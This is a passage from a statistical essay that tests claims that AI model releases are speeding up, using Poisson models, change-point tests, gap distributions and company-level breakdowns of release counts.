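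That sensitivity is reasonable for a machine, whose clock starts when someone switches it on, but a list of model releases has no natural starting point. If the window opens exactly on the first release, t₁ is zero and the power-law formula fails. In the log-linear model, moving the start of the clock changes a but not the growth rate.

Both models can also be fitted to yearly counts. The table shows the deviance of each, which measures how poorly a model fits the counts and is zero for a perfect match. The drop in deviance from the first row to another row is the likelihood-ratio statistic for the model in that row.

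| Model | Ten companies | Seven companies |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 52.8 | 19.9 |
| Power law | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| Log-linear | 5.9 | 0.8 |

*Own calculation from the counts and window lengths above.*

A constant rate fits neither list. The log-linear model lowers the deviance by 46.9 on the ten-company list and by 19.1 on the seven-company list, both far above the threshold of 3.84. On the seven-company list, this is much stronger evidence than any comparison of neighbouring years, because it uses all four counts at once.

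However, the lists fit different growth patterns. The ten-company counts closely follow a power law with β of about 1.8, in which percentage growth declines over time. The seven-company counts fit steady growth of about 82 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly 40 to 140 per cent. Both models have two parameters. In that case, NIST suggests choosing the one with the higher likelihood unless there is a good reason to prefer the other.

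The power law's good fit is partly luck, since its clock starts in January 2023 only because the comparison does. The tracker goes back to June 2018 and has eight releases before 2023. A power law starting in 2018 would need a β of nearly 6 to match both the count of eight at the start of 2023 and the count of 223 by July 2026. Growth does decline in the counts since 2023, but the exponent of 1.8 depends on the start date and isn't a property of the industry.

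### Choosing the split after seeing the dates

The conditional test assumes that the analyst chose the two periods without looking at the dates. But people often notice a busy stretch and then date the acceleration from its beginning.

A widely shared claim about release speed uses such a split. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026; the title begins "A new flagship every 6 days on average") reported that Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 46 days in the first half of 2026 to 26 days in the second. The article counts eight Anthropic models up to 22 September. A 46-day gap implies about four releases in the first 181 days, leaving about four for the next 84 days. With those counts, the p-value is 0.23 (own calculation), even if mid-year was the only split considered.

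If an analyst tries many dates and keeps the one with the largest difference, the usual threshold no longer works. For a split that leaves k₁ releases in t₁ days and k₂ in t₂ days, the likelihood-ratio statistic is

LR = 2 × [k₁ ln(k₁ / t₁) + k₂ ln(k₂ / t₂) − n ln(n / (t₁ + t₂))]

Any term with a count of zero equals zero. If the rate hasn't changed, the value for a split chosen in advance will exceed 3.84 about 5 per cent of the time. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz, 2022) explains that the maximum over all splits doesn't follow the chi-squared distribution, even with unlimited data.

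Searching every date in the middle 70 per cent of the window while keeping the threshold at 3.84 produces a false alarm about 40 per cent of the time. Reducing that risk to 5 per cent requires a threshold of about 8.9 (own calculation from a large-sample approximation).

Simulation gives a threshold that suits the actual list. The method again uses the fact that, for a known total, constant-rate events are spread independently and evenly over the window, as *Minimax and adaptive tests for detecting abrupt and possibly transitory changes* (2021) explains:

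1. Decide which split dates to allow, for example those with at least three months on either side.
2. Calculate LR for every allowed split of the real list and keep the largest value.
3. Draw n random dates from the same window, run the identical search on them, and keep the largest value again.
4. Repeat the third step 10,000 times.
5. The p-value is the share of simulated lists whose largest value is at least as high as the real one.

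The simulation must copy everything the analyst did. If the analyst looked only for rises, the simulated search should also look only for rises. If the analyst tried three lists of companies and reported the best result, each simulated run should do the same, although this requires simulating the overlap between the lists.

When there are only a few possible splits, a simpler correction is to multiply the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons. The smallest of the three p-values on the seven-company list is 0.032, which becomes about 0.10. The smallest on the ten-company list is so low that tripling it doesn't change the conclusion. This correction is stricter than necessary when the comparisons overlap, as they do for neighbouring split dates.

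Searching for the date of a change also reduces the power to detect it. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz simulated series with about 100 events whose rate rose by two-thirds halfway through. A search with a properly adjusted threshold detected the change in half of them. If the date had been known in advance, the conditional test would have detected it in roughly two-thirds (own calculation).

The estimated jump is too large even when the p-value is correct, because the search picks the date that makes the difference look greatest, and only large differences pass the test. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz measured this on simulated data with normally distributed noise. When the test had about an even chance of finding the change, the average estimate was 62 per cent too high. With four times as much data, the excess fell to 7 per cent. An analyst who picks March from the chart and reports that releases "doubled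 from March" should expect the true increase to be smaller.

False alarms also tend to fall near the beginning or end of the data, where a few events can produce an extreme average. This is a problem for claims about AI because the supposed change is nearly always recent. Requiring a minimum length for each period helps, but it delays any finding that the pace has changed.

People who follow releases closely test repeatedly without noticing it, because each new model gives them another chance to announce an acceleration. *Sequential Change Detection in the Presence of Unknown Parameters* (2013) describes a method for this situation that recalculates the maximum over all splits after each new observation. Its thresholds are set to control how long the monitoring runs, on average, before a false alarm. The version for exponentially distributed observations would suit the gaps between releases.

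### Higher, still rising, or rising ever faster?

"Releases are speeding up" can mean that the release rate is higher than it used to be, that it is still rising, or that its growth is getting faster. Each needs its own test, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

Comparing an early period with a late one is enough to show whether the rate has risen, and under the counting rules these lists use, it clearly has. Between 2023 and 2026 it rose by a factor of 4.5 on the ten-company list (z = 6.4) and 4.3 on the seven-company list (z = 3.9). 新智元 reports a similar change for OpenAI and Anthropic alone, from one model every 73 days in 2023 to one every 18 days in 2026. The 2023 figure implies five releases that year, and the article counts 14 in the first 265 days of 2026 (p = 0.005, own calculation).

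Testing whether the rate is still rising requires recent data, because an old rise is enough to make a trend test on the whole period significant. The ten-company list has a very strong upward trend since 2023 but almost none between 2025 and 2026. The right approach is to compare the latest two periods, or to run Laplace's test or the log-linear model on a recent window whose start was fixed in advance.

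Tunguz, an investor, looked at such a window using the catalogue of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. He found that the major labs released about 20 models a month from November 2025 to mid-August 2026, with a flat trend. This agrees with the ten-company list and seems to conflict with the seven-company one.

Nine and a half months is too short to measure annual growth precisely, though. At twenty a month, the period contains about 190 releases. Even if the estimated growth were exactly zero, the 95 per cent interval would run from a fall of 47 per cent a year to a rise of 87 per cent (own calculation), which just includes the 82 per cent growth on the seven-company list. A flat line over this period is therefore compatible with a rate that is still rising quickly, and bursts of releases would widen the interval further.

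Growth that is itself getting faster is a stronger claim. A rate that grows by 60 per cent every year produces ever shorter gaps and an ever steeper chart, although its growth rate never changes. To detect a change in growth, an analyst adds a term to the log-linear model:

λ(t) = e^(a + bt + ct²)

If c is positive, percentage growth is increasing. The likelihood-ratio test compares this model with the one in which c is zero. A rough version of the test needs only the counts k₁, k₂ and k₃ from three periods of equal length. Growth increased if k₁k₃ / k₂² is greater than 1, and the logarithm of this ratio has a standard error of √(1/k₁ + 4/k₂ + 1/k₃).

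On the ten-company list, the counts for 2023 to 2025 give 21 × 84 / 55², or 0.58, with a z of −1.5. Adding 2026 and fitting the full model gives a negative c and a p-value of about 0.02, which is fairly good evidence that growth slowed. On the seven-company list, the extra term improves the fit by less than 0.8, far short of 3.84. Neither list gives evidence that growth is getting faster, although four counts would reveal only a large change.

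Forecasts often assume such a change without stating it. 新智元 quotes Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, predicting that at the current pace there will be a model every day by early 2027. He was sharing the chart with the gaps of 73 and 18 days. Those gaps imply growth of about 63 per cent a year. At that rate, OpenAI and Anthropic together would reach one model a day in about 2032 (own calculation).

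## What do the gaps between releases reveal?

The average gaps of 73 and 18 days behind Mostaque's forecast add almost nothing to the counts, since 365 days divided by five releases is 73 days. The individual gaps are more informative because they show whether releases are evenly spaced or clustered. Twelve releases a year could come once a month or in three bursts of four, and the average gap would be about 30 days either way. The two patterns call for different trend tests, and people who need the next model would face very different waits.

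### Regular, random or bursty?

The coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, measures how uneven the gaps are. Perfectly even spacing has a CV of 0, a constant-rate Poisson process has a CV of 1, and bursts raise the CV above 1. Among the invented sequences of eight dates, the regular one has a CV of 0.03 and the triggered one 1.4.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) lists release dates for 20 general-purpose models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI released between 7 August 2025 and 27 May 2026. The 19 gaps range from 1 to 49 days, with a mean of 15.4, a median of 10 and a coefficient of variation (CV) of 0.94 (own calculation). A constant-rate Poisson process would produce about the same amount of variation. The squared CV of m gaps from such a process averages (m − 1)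 / (m + 1), which is 0.90 for 19 gaps, and the observed value is 0.88.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because chance typically moves the CV of 19 Poisson gaps by about 0.2 in either direction. According to *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena* (2024), the CV of the gaps between n events also can't exceed roughly √(n − 1), so five release dates can't have a CV much above 2, however bursty the company's releases are.

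The hazard describes the same differences from the point of view of someone waiting. It is the chance per day that the next release comes now, given the time since the last one:

h(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t))

Here f is the probability density of the gap length and F(t) is the probability that a gap lasts no longer than t. A Poisson process has a constant hazard. The hazard rises as the weeks pass if releases are regular, but if they come in bursts it is highest just after a release and then falls. According to *Count Models Based on Weibull Interarrival Times* (Adrian, Bradlow and colleagues, 2013), the CV is below 1 when the hazard rises steadily and above 1 when it falls steadily.

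Analysts often model the gaps as a renewal process, in which every gap is an independent draw from the same distribution. A common choice is the Weibull distribution, where the probability that a gap lasts longer than t is e^(−(αt)^β). The shape parameter β determines whether the chance of a release, given that none has come yet, rises, falls or stays constant as the gap lengthens. With a mean gap of 30 days, this daily chance changes as follows:

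| Weibull shape | CV | After 10 days | After 30 days | After 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (regular) | 0.52 | 1.7% | 5.2% | 10.5% |
| 1 (Poisson) | 1.00 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 0.75 (bursty) | 1.35 | 3.8% | 2.8% | 2.4% |

*Own calculation.*

The gamma distribution is the other common choice. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (Lindqvist, 2006) describes how it arises when someone records only every k-th event of a Poisson process, which gives a CV of 1/√k. If a company finishes updates at random times and releases every fourth one, its gaps have a CV of 0.5. If it instead gives each update a one-in-four chance of release, the CV stays at 1. Both policies produce the same number of releases a year on average, so we can tell them apart only by their gaps.

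### One company's gaps and a whole list's

The release dates of the 20 models look random as a single sequence, but each company's releases look more regular. The CV is 0.68 for OpenAI, 0.42 for Anthropic, 0.57 for xAI and 0.41 for Google (own calculation). These values are only weak evidence of regular schedules, because with three to five gaps per company, even a Poisson process would usually give a CV below 1. Merging many unrelated schedules also tends to produce a sequence that looks like a Poisson process, so a CV near 1 for a whole list shows little about how any one company plans its releases.

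*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) compares Reddit posts before and after 35 releases up to December 2025. To minimise overlap with a company's neighbouring releases, the paper plots the gaps between each company's releases and uses the shortest as the length of the comparison period, except for OpenAI, where it uses the second shortest. It counts a generation such as Claude 4.5 as one release, however many tiers it has.

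| Company | Releases | Gaps | Shortest gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9 | 8 | 3 (next shortest 46) |
| Anthropic | 7 | 6 | 55 |
| Meta | 6 | 5 | 64 |
| Google | 5 | 4 | 104 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 3 | 25 |
| xAI | 4 | 3 | 131 |

OpenAI's gaps range from three days between GPT-4.1 and o3, by Rahimzadeh and colleagues' count, to roughly 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Its eight gaps average about four and a half months, and the two extremes alone imply a coefficient of variation (CV) of about 0.9 or more (own calculation).

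The shortest gaps are a poor basis for comparing companies, because a company with more gaps has more chances of a short one. If gaps follow an exponential distribution, the shortest of k gaps averages 1/k of the mean gap. OpenAI's shortest gap would average three-eighths of xAI's even if both companies released at the same rate.

Combining several companies' gaps in one histogram can also create false bursts. Lindqvist describes Proschan's 1963 study of air-conditioning failures on Boeing 720 aircraft. Each of the 17 systems seemed to fail at a constant rate, but the rates differed between planes, so the combined gaps had a falling hazard (p = 0.007). A histogram that mixes a company that releases often with one that releases rarely, or gaps from 2023 with gaps from 2026, could look bursty for the same reason.

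### Correcting a trend test for uneven gaps

Laplace's test compares the average release date with the middle of the period, and it assumes that the gaps between releases are those of a Poisson process. When gaps are regular, chance moves the average date very little, but a single cluster of releases can move it a long way.

In a long sequence with no trend, the standard deviation of the test's z-score is roughly equal to the CV, not 1 as the test assumes. At the usual threshold of 1.64, the false-alarm rate is about 0.05 per cent for a CV of 0.5, 14 per cent for a CV of 1.5 and 21 per cent for a CV of 2 (own calculation). The threshold is therefore much too strict for a company that keeps to a schedule and too loose for one that releases in bursts.

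Lewis and Robinson noticed in 1974 that Laplace's test often found trends where none could exist, and they proposed a simple correction:

corrected z = Laplace's z / CV

Kvaløy and Lindqvist (2018), in *A Class of Tests for Trend in Time Censored Recurrent Event Data*, adapt it to lists that stop on a fixed date, as most release lists do. Their medical example shows how much Laplace's test can understate the evidence for a trend when gaps are regular. In 19 fasting people, the gaps between cycles of bowel movement had a CV of 0.53. Laplace's test gave a z of 1.95 and a two-sided p-value of 0.051, just short of significance. Dividing by the CV raised z to 3.67 and reduced the p-value to 0.00024.

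The correction changes little for the 20 models. When the first and last releases are excluded because they set the ends of the window, Laplace's z is 1.16 and the corrected value is 1.24, with a p-value of 0.11 for a rise in the release rate (own calculation). Neither test shows clear evidence of a trend over these ten months.

The same correction would shrink the ten-company list's z for 2025 from 2.5 to 0.9 if the variance of its monthly counts were seven times their mean. Over long periods, the ratio of variance to mean approaches the squared CV of the gaps if the gaps are independent. If short gaps tend to follow short gaps, the CV understates the burstiness, and the variance of the counts is a safer guide.

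A real trend also mixes long early gaps with short late ones, which inflates the CV and makes the corrected test less sensitive. Some analysts avoid this by estimating the variance from the differences between neighbouring gaps, which a gradual trend barely affects. For the invented sequence with a rising rate, the CV is 0.61 by the ordinary method and 0.33 by this one, so the correction raises Laplace's z from 1.5 to 2.4 and 4.5 respectively (own calculation).

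Kvaløy and Lindqvist preferred the ordinary method because the alternative had less satisfactory false-alarm rates in their simulations. For very short lists, they suggest shuffling the complete gaps many times and counting how often a shuffled list has a trend as strong as the real one.

### How long is the wait from a random day?

If releases come 15 days apart on average, someone who starts waiting on a random day might expect to wait half of that. This is right only if the gaps are all equal. A random day is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one, in proportion to their lengths, and the wait then averages half of that longer gap. Averaging over all the gaps gives

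mean wait = (mean gap / 2) × (1 + CV²)

This result is known as the waiting-time paradox. Masuda and Hiraoka (2020), in *Waiting-time paradox in 1922*, derive it and translate an early account by the physicist Torahiko Terada, who timed trams in Tokyo. The 20 southbound trams he recorded one evening were 100 seconds apart on average. A passenger arriving at a random moment between the first and the last would have waited 75 seconds on average, compared with 50 if the trams had been evenly spaced (own calculation from his times).

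The paradox has a practical drawback for the research method that Thomas and colleagues propose. A researcher who uses a language model to label data can keep adjusting the instructions until the result looks significant. To prevent this, Thomas and colleagues suggest publishing the full analysis plan, then waiting for the next suitable model to be released and running the plan on that, since nobody can have tuned the instructions to it. They report a mean wait of 14.5 days and a median of 10.3 for a researcher who starts on a random day between the first and last releases on their list.

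The mean gap between releases is 15.4 days, but a random day falls in a gap that averages 29 days, because longer gaps contain more days. The three longest gaps take up 47 per cent of the period, and the longest spans the winter holidays (own calculation). The formula reproduces the mean wait for the next release, since half of 15.4 days multiplied by 1.88 is 14.5 days. Thomas and colleagues followed their own method when they registered their plan on 25 March 2026 and waited six days for Grok 4.20.

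People can therefore feel that the pace has changed when the release rate hasn't. At 24 releases a year, the mean wait for the next release is 7.6 days with even spacing, 15 days with Poisson gaps and 38 days with a CV of 2. A company can shorten its customers' average wait by spacing the same number of launches more evenly.

### Why shrinking gaps can be an illusion

Headlines about shrinking gaps often compare a short recent period with a longer earlier one. A short period can't contain a long gap, and it can also miss a shorter gap that starts before the period or ends after it. Kivelä and Porter (2014) show in *Estimating inter-event time distributions from finite observation periods in communication networks* that the number of complete gaps of length τ in a period of length T is proportional to their true frequency multiplied by (T − τ). The share of gaps missed grows steadily with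 their length.

Suppose releases follow a constant-rate Poisson process with a true mean gap of 30 days, and an analyst averages only the gaps that lie completely inside the window. Over many such windows, the average would be as follows:

| Length of window | Average complete gap |
|---|---|
| 360 days | 27.3 days |
| 180 days | 24.1 days |
| 90 days | 18.3 days |
| 30 days | 8.5 days |

*Own calculation from Kivelä and Porter's formula.*

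An analyst who compares a full year with the latest quarter would typically find that gaps had shrunk by a third, even if the pace of releases had not changed. 新智元 claims that Anthropic's average gap fell from 46 to 26 days, or 43 per cent, but it compares a half-year with a period of 84 days. If the true mean had stayed at 46 days, complete gaps in windows of those lengths would average 32 and 21 days, a fall of 35 per cent (own calculation). If the article left out incomplete gaps, the difference in window length could account for most of the reported fall.

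As a rule of thumb, Kivelä and Porter say the error is below 1 per cent when the window is over 100 times as long as the longest gap. A list whose longest gap is 49 days would therefore need more than 13 years of data. They also reanalysed an existing data set of emails among 3,188 people over 83 days. The average complete gap was 0.9 days, but correcting for the window raised it to 1.5 days.

The unfinished gap at the end of a list is particularly easy to overlook. In the invented triggered sequence, the completed gaps as of 30 September are 2, 5, 104 and 3 days, which average 28.5 days, but 117 days have passed since the last release. For exponential gaps, the standard estimate of the mean adds those 117 days to the total time but still divides by the four completed gaps. This gives 231 / 4, or about 58 days, which is about twice the average of the completed gaps alone.

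When the distribution of gaps is unknown, Kivelä and Porter use the Kaplan–Meier method from survival analysis, which treats the unfinished gap as lasting at least 117 days.

Releases on the same day cause a different error because they add gaps of zero. Suppose a company's launches follow a Poisson process with a mean gap of 30 days, and it starts selling every model in three sizes. In a list with one row per size, the average gap falls to 10 days, the median gap drops to zero, and the CV rises from 1 to 2.2 (own calculation). An analyst could wrongly conclude that releases have sped up and become burstier, although the launch dates follow the same process as before.

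Medians are popular because one long gap can't distort them, but a median of only a few gaps is very unstable. If five gaps are drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days, their median falls between 6 and 50 days 90 per cent of the time. When five such gaps from one period are compared with five from the next, the second median is half the first or less 21 per cent of the time, even though the release rate is constant (own calculations).

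### Stretching time to check a model

Gaps can also show whether a fitted model describes the data well, but raw gaps from different years aren't comparable when the release rate changes. The seven-company list had 8 releases in 293 days of 2023, so 0.8 releases would be expected in a 30-day gap. It had 23 releases in 197 days of 2026, so 1.2 would be expected in a 10-day gap. The 10-day gap was therefore longer relative to the pace at the time.

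The time-rescaling check applies this idea to the whole sequence by replacing each gap with the number of releases that the model expected during it. For the log-linear model, in which the rate is e^(a + bt), the rescaled gap between releases at times s and t is

(e^a / b) × (e^(bt) − e^(bs))

If the model is right, the rescaled gaps are independent and exponential with a mean of 1. Too many values near zero suggest bursts that the model doesn't capture, and values that are all close to 1 suggest a schedule. Lindqvist describes a trend-renewal process, in which the rescaled gaps may have any distribution. Their CV then measures how regular or bursty the releases are, separately from any trend in their rate.

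The gaps between the 20 models' releases are consistent with a constant release rate. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest difference between the observed share of gaps below any given length and the share expected under a constant rate, is 0.12. The correlation between neighbouring gaps is −0.18. Both values are well within the range expected by chance for so few gaps (own calculations).

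The standard threshold for 19 gaps is 0.30, but it applies only when the mean gap is known beforehand. Here the mean comes from the same gaps, which makes the model fit them more closely, so the correct threshold is about 0.24. An analyst who used 0.30 would accept some models that should be rejected.

Baars, Can and Laeven (2025), in *Asymptotically distribution-free goodness-of-fit testing for point processes*, show that ignoring this problem can change the conclusion. Their test adjusts for the fitted parameters so that, given enough data, the same thresholds apply to many kinds of model. It rejected an epidemic model of Rocky Mountain spotted fever cases in Florida that the usual tests had accepted. It also indicated that a standard earthquake model fitted less well than those tests suggested. The method assumes that no two events happen at once, so an analyst has to merge same-day releases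 before using it.

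## Is each company releasing faster, or are more companies releasing?

An industry's release rate is the sum of its companies' rates. If λᵢ(t) is the rate of company i at time t, and there are m companies, then

λ(t) = λ₁(t) + λ₂(t) + … + λₘ(t)

The total can rise because companies speed up or because m grows, and a test on the merged list can't tell which.

Suppose three companies each release four models a year, 12 in all. If three more companies start the next year at the same pace, the total doubles to 24 and the average gap between releases halves from 30 days to 15. The conditional test for two periods gives a p-value of 0.03 for a rise, although no company is releasing faster. Companies closing can also hide a real speed-up. If two of the six companies then close and the other four each speed up to six releases a year, the total stays at 24.

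Segreto calls the industry's near-daily stream of releases "largely a composition effect" for this reason. That explains the near-daily rate, since no single company releases anywhere near that often, but his own figures don't support it as an explanation of why the rate grew. Between 2024 and 2026, the average gap between releases on his whole list shrank by a factor of 3.6. Anthropic and OpenAI, both on the list from the start, sped up about as much over the same period. Anthropic's average gap fell from 116 days to 29, a factor of 4, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 35, a factor of 2.9.

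### Who produced the rise from 2025 to 2026?

Epoch AI's table supports a different answer for the most recent year. If a developer's releases on the same day are counted as one, the total for January to August rose from 34 in 2025 to 51 in 2026. The breakdown below treats a developer as established if the table includes a model it released in 2024, so the 2025 and 2026 releases don't affect which developers are in that group.

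| Developer | Jan–Aug 2025 | Jan–Aug 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 9 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 7 |
| Alibaba | 3 | 9 |
| xAI | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 3 |
| Mistral | 3 | 1 |
| Meta | 2 | 3 |
| NVIDIA | 0 | 1 |
| **Established developers** | **33** | **40** |
| Moonshot AI | 1 | 4 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 3 |
| MiniMax | 0 | 3 |
| Thinking Machines | 0 | 1 |
| **Newcomers** | **1** | **11** |

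*Own calculation from Epoch AI's table.*

Newcomers account for 10 of the 17 extra releases, and Alibaba accounts for 6 of the 7 from established developers. Without Alibaba, the established developers went from 30 releases to 31. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta together went from 21 to 22. The p-value for a rise is 0.04 across all developers but 0.24 for the established ones, whose rate ratio is 1.21 (95 per cent interval about 0.75 to 2).

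A cruder method divides total releases by the number of active developers. The number of developers rose from 9 to 13, while releases per developer rose only from 3.8 to 3.9, which would suggest that new developers account for almost all of the increase. This average is misleading because a new developer with one release lowers it even if every other developer has sped up. Following the same developers through both periods avoids this problem.

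A company that appears new in the table may have been releasing models for years. Z.ai released ChatGLM2 in June 2023, and its return to the table in September 2025 partly reflects which models people chose to test.

As models improve, more companies pass any fixed quality score, so a tracker that counts only models above that score would show more releases over time even if every company kept its old pace. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six companies with a model scoring above 50 on its intelligence index in mid-July 2026, up from two in early June.

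Over a longer period, the established companies did speed up. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had 10 releases in Epoch AI's table in 2023, 22 in 2024, 30 in 2025 and 22 in the first eight months of 2026, so most of the increase came before 2026. Laplace's test on those 84 dates gives a z of 3.4. Tested separately, Google has a z of 2.2, Anthropic 2.1, OpenAI 1.7 and Meta 0.6 (own calculation). The table probably overstates the growth somewhat, because its coverage of 2023 is thin and omits, for example, the first Claude. Even so, it is hard to attribute an increase this large to new companies entering the market, because the counts cover the same four companies throughout.

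### Why merged schedules look random

A simple example shows why merged schedules tend to resemble a Poisson process even when each one is regular. Suppose m companies each release a model exactly every T days, and their starting dates are unrelated. Just after one company's release, each of the others is equally likely to be at any point in its cycle, so the probability that nobody releases anything for the next t days is

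(1 − t/T)^(m − 1)

When m is large, this is close to e^(−mt/T), the exponential distribution that a constant-rate Poisson process would give. With ten companies on 90-day cycles, the average gap is nine days, and 13.4 per cent of gaps exceed 18 days, compared with 13.5 per cent for a Poisson process with the same average.

For m such companies, the coefficient of variation (CV) of the merged gaps is √((m − 1) / (m + 1)), which is 0.58 for two companies, 0.82 for five and 0.90 for ten. The next release on the merged list usually comes from a different company than the last one, so knowing the time since the last release helps little in predicting the next. The general result, the Palm–Khintchine theorem, doesn't require exact cycles, but it does require the companies to act independently, which rivals may not do.

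Release counts stay regular when the companies are merged. In the ten-company example, every 90-day stretch contains exactly ten releases, whereas Poisson counts would typically vary by about three either way. Dividing Laplace's z by the merged CV of 0.90 would therefore be the wrong correction. It would hardly change the result, although the average release date varies far less than that CV implies. For independent companies, the right divisor is close to the CV of a typical single company.

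### Two accelerating companies?

In June 2026 SwiftAlerts plotted releases by company and concluded that Anthropic and OpenAI were accelerating while Google, Meta and DeepSeek weren't. The chart covers the 14 quarters from the start of 2023 to mid-2026 and counts flagship models and major new versions. SwiftAlerts leaves out "point releases" to avoid mistaking version-number inflation for speed, but it includes GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5, which have version numbers that look like point releases. Someone else applying the same rule could easily produce a different list, as SwiftAlerts acknowledges.

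SwiftAlerts also plots each company's releases over the previous four quarters, alongside the cumulative counts. Neighbouring points on these curves share three of their four quarters, and one busy quarter lifts the curve for a year, so a few releases can produce a smooth upward bend. Anthropic's yearly rate roughly tripled to 6, and OpenAI's more than doubled to 5. The p-value is 0.14 for a rise from 2 releases to 6 and 0.23 for a rise from 2 to 5 (own calculations).

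Comparing the latest year with all ten earlier quarters uses more of the data:

| Company | First ten quarters | Latest four quarters | Rate ratio | p for a rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 6 | 2.1 | 0.14 |
| OpenAI | 6 | 5 | 2.1 | 0.18 |
| Google | 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 2 | 1.7 | 0.44 |
| Meta | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| All five | 27 | 17 | 1.6 | 0.10 |

*Own calculation from the totals that SwiftAlerts reports.*

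None of the rises is significant, and Google's is as well supported as OpenAI's. Nothing in the counts sets Google's late releases apart from other companies', though SwiftAlerts may be right to treat its busy second quarter of 2026 as a catch-up. DeepSeek's ratio is too high because it is calculated over ten earlier quarters. The company's first counted model, DeepSeek-V2, came out in May 2024, so it had only about five. With that correction, its release rate hardly changed.

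The claim that two companies accelerated and three didn't requires a test of the difference between the two groups. Anthropic and OpenAI made 11 of their 24 releases in the latest year, and the other three companies made 6 of their 20 (p = 0.22, own calculation). Meta made none of its seven releases that year. Without Meta, the other group's count is 6 of 13, and the share is 46 per cent for both groups, so the contrast depends entirely on Meta.

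That zero is doubtful. Epoch AI's table lists Meta's Muse Spark as released on 8 April 2026, within SwiftAlerts' latest year, but SwiftAlerts' rule mentions only Llama models for Meta, and Muse Spark began a new product line. Whether Muse Spark was a frontier model is debatable. It scored 152.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), above the 149.2 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which SwiftAlerts counts, but Segreto wrote in July that Meta had released no frontier language model since Llama 4. By August, Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) described both Meta and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, as competitive again. In autumn 2026, LM Market Cap's *AI Model Release Tracker* showed nine Meta releases in 180 days.

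Google's pace depends just as much on which models are counted. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported in early September that the flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google had expected to release in June, hadn't appeared. The smaller, faster Flash models had come out about every 35 days, but Google hadn't released a flagship Pro model since February. Segreto found that Google's average gap had widened in 2026, but by 18 November Artificial Analysis was writing that Google "continues to accelerate its release cadence".

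LM Market Cap automatically labels companies by comparing their release rate over the last 90 days with their overall monthly rate. It labels Anthropic "Accelerating" because its rate rose from 2.1 releases a month overall to 2.7 in the last 90 days. At the overall rate, Anthropic would average about six releases in 90 days, and chance alone would produce eight or more 28 per cent of the time. OpenAI's rise from 2.4 to 6.7 a month is far too large to be explained by chance under a Poisson process, but this evidence is weaker because releases in the catalogue come in bursts and include many variants. The overall rate also includes each company's early years, so a company that sped up long ago and then held steady can still be labelled "Accelerating".

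### How many releases would be enough?

A single company's release count is weak evidence either way, so "not accelerating" here mostly means that there is too little data to tell. If Anthropic's underlying release rate had doubled in the latest year, a test on 13 releases would have had only a 34 per cent chance of detecting it. For DeepSeek, with five releases, the chance is 13 per cent (own calculations).

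The sample needed for a given rise follows from the standard error of the logarithm of the rate ratio, which for two equal periods is √(1/k₁ + 1/k₂). Suppose the rate doubles and the list has n releases in total. On average a third of them fall in the first period and two-thirds in the second, so

standard error = √(3/n + 3/(2n)) = √(4.5/n)

A one-sided test at the 5 per cent level needs an estimate 1.645 standard errors above zero. To pass that mark 80 per cent of the time, the true value has to lie another 0.842 standard errors higher, making 2.487 in all. The logarithm of 2 is 0.693, so

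n = 4.5 × (2.487 / 0.693)² ≈ 58

For a rise by any factor r, the formula is n = (1 + r)² / r × (2.487 / ln r)². The table assumes that each company starts at four releases a year and that the change comes halfway through the data.

| True rise | Releases needed | Time with one company | Time with ten companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 157 | 31 years | 3.1 years |
| Doubling | 58 | 9.7 years | 1 year |
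| Tripling | 28 | 3.5 years | 4 months |

*Own calculation.*

A company is unlikely to keep one steady release rate for five years and another for the next five, so for most companies, flagship releases alone will never be enough to test whether the rate doubled. Counting smaller models gives more events but makes the result depend more on how a company names and divides its products.

Showing that one group of companies accelerated and another didn't takes even more data, because the errors in the two groups' ratios add up. If both groups start at the same rate and one doubles while the other stays constant, reaching the same statistical power takes about 225 releases (own calculation), and SwiftAlerts has 44.

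### Pooling companies without mixing them

The simplest remedy is to follow a fixed panel of companies, named in advance, for the same period, including any that stop releasing models. Those that stop are easy to leave out. Epoch AI's table lists four releases between April 2023 and May 2024 by the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, and none after that. Someone listing the major developers in 2026 would probably omit the institute, and so exclude a developer whose release rate fell. The panel also needs a rule for mergers, so that xAI's move into SpaceX doesn't count as one exit and one entry.

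Poisson regression extends this to companies with different observation periods. In its basic form,

ln(expected releases) = aᵢ + b × t + ln(days observed)

Here aᵢ is a separate level for each company and b is a trend shared by all of them. The model can include both frequent and infrequent releasers because it estimates the trend only from changes within companies. In the invented industry that grew from three companies to six, the newcomers have their own levels and no observed days in the first year, so the model correctly estimates b as zero. If a newcomer's observation period starts on its first release, that release has to be left out.

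When every company is observed over the same window, the companies' levels cancel out, as the unknown rate does in the conditional test, so the regression gives the same trend as the panel's totals. The regression's estimate for Epoch AI's established developers is therefore the same 21 per cent rise.

The regression can also test whether companies' trends differ, by comparing the shared b with a separate b for each company. For those nine developers, the chi-squared statistic is 7.0 with 8 degrees of freedom (p ≈ 0.5; own calculation, approximate because the counts are small). Differences like Alibaba's tripling and Mistral's fall from three to one are about what chance would produce if all nine had changed by the same proportion.

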